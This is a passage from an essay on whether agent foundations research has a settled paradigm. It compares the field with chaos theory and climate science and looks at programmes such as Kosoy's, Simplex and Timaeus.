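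That is still a claim about the world, and forecasters can use it. Since 1992, major weather centres have regularly run many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If the results soon disagree, forecasters know not to rely on any single forecast very far ahead. A mathematical concept can therefore gain acceptance by helping people judge how far ahead their predictions will hold, as well as by producing predictions.

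A theory's acceptance can also vary from one application to another. Mathematicians could agree on what chaos was while ecologists disagreed about whether it was relevant to their work. Elizabeth first trusted a popular book on chaos partly because it matched what she had learned in an ecology course. In *Chaos Theory in Ecology*, she reports later learning that her professor had been one of perhaps three theoretical ecologists in the country who taught or believed that chaos had applications to ecology. Interest has since returned, and researchers are trying to make the theory useful there.

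A partly mathematical field can therefore have a paradigm, but agent foundations lacks a definition of an agent that is as widely accepted as the definition of chaos. Altair points out that being chaotic is a mathematical property that a system of equations either has or doesn't have. An ecologist who doubts chaos theory can test for chaos in a particular population, whereas someone who doubts a theory of agents may first have to argue about whether the system is an agent.

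### One field, several paradigms or a common motive?

If this were a single field that had not yet found its paradigm, we would expect most groups to be arguing about fundamentals. Altair's work fits that description, as does much of the debate about FDT. Kosoy's programme doesn't, because her later papers solve problems that the earlier ones left open. Simplex doesn't either, because it has a method that researchers can apply to new processes without first debating the nature of agency.

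These are more plausibly separate disciplines whose members share a motive. Kosoy uses learning theory, Simplex uses computational mechanics and Timaeus uses a branch of statistics, all of which predate these programmes. A comment under *What's next for the field of agent foundations* compares agent foundations to climate science. Many climate scientists want to reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is to understand the climate, and it would be strange for journals to reject papers with no clear use in reducing that harm. The commenter thinks people should likewise study agents as a subject in its own right.

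But climate scientists share an object of study as well as a motive. ARC and Kosoy have less in common, since a network can be worth explaining even if it isn't an agent. Still, the programmes sometimes use or correct each other's theorems, which we wouldn't expect if they shared only a motive. In *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, Ammann hopes for more of this. She wants a wide range of methods and assumptions but a narrow set of leading questions, with regular contact between the groups so they can compare answers.

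Theoretical agent research is best described overall as several small paradigms. It resembles what Masterman called multiple-paradigm science, since most of the programmes solve real puzzles of their own. The programmes that borrow most from an established discipline fit this description best. Researchers in functional decision theory favour a particular set of problems but have no agreed way to judge a solution, so it hardly counts as even a small paradigm.

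The question of what an agent is, which gives agent foundations its name, is still at an earlier stage. When Elizabeth asked whether the field was reducing anyone's confusion yet, Altair answered, "Oh, no." The MIRI staff member who praised the agent foundations team would disagree, since they thought many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. Both could be right if those ideas have given people shared terms for discussing agency but left them confused about it.
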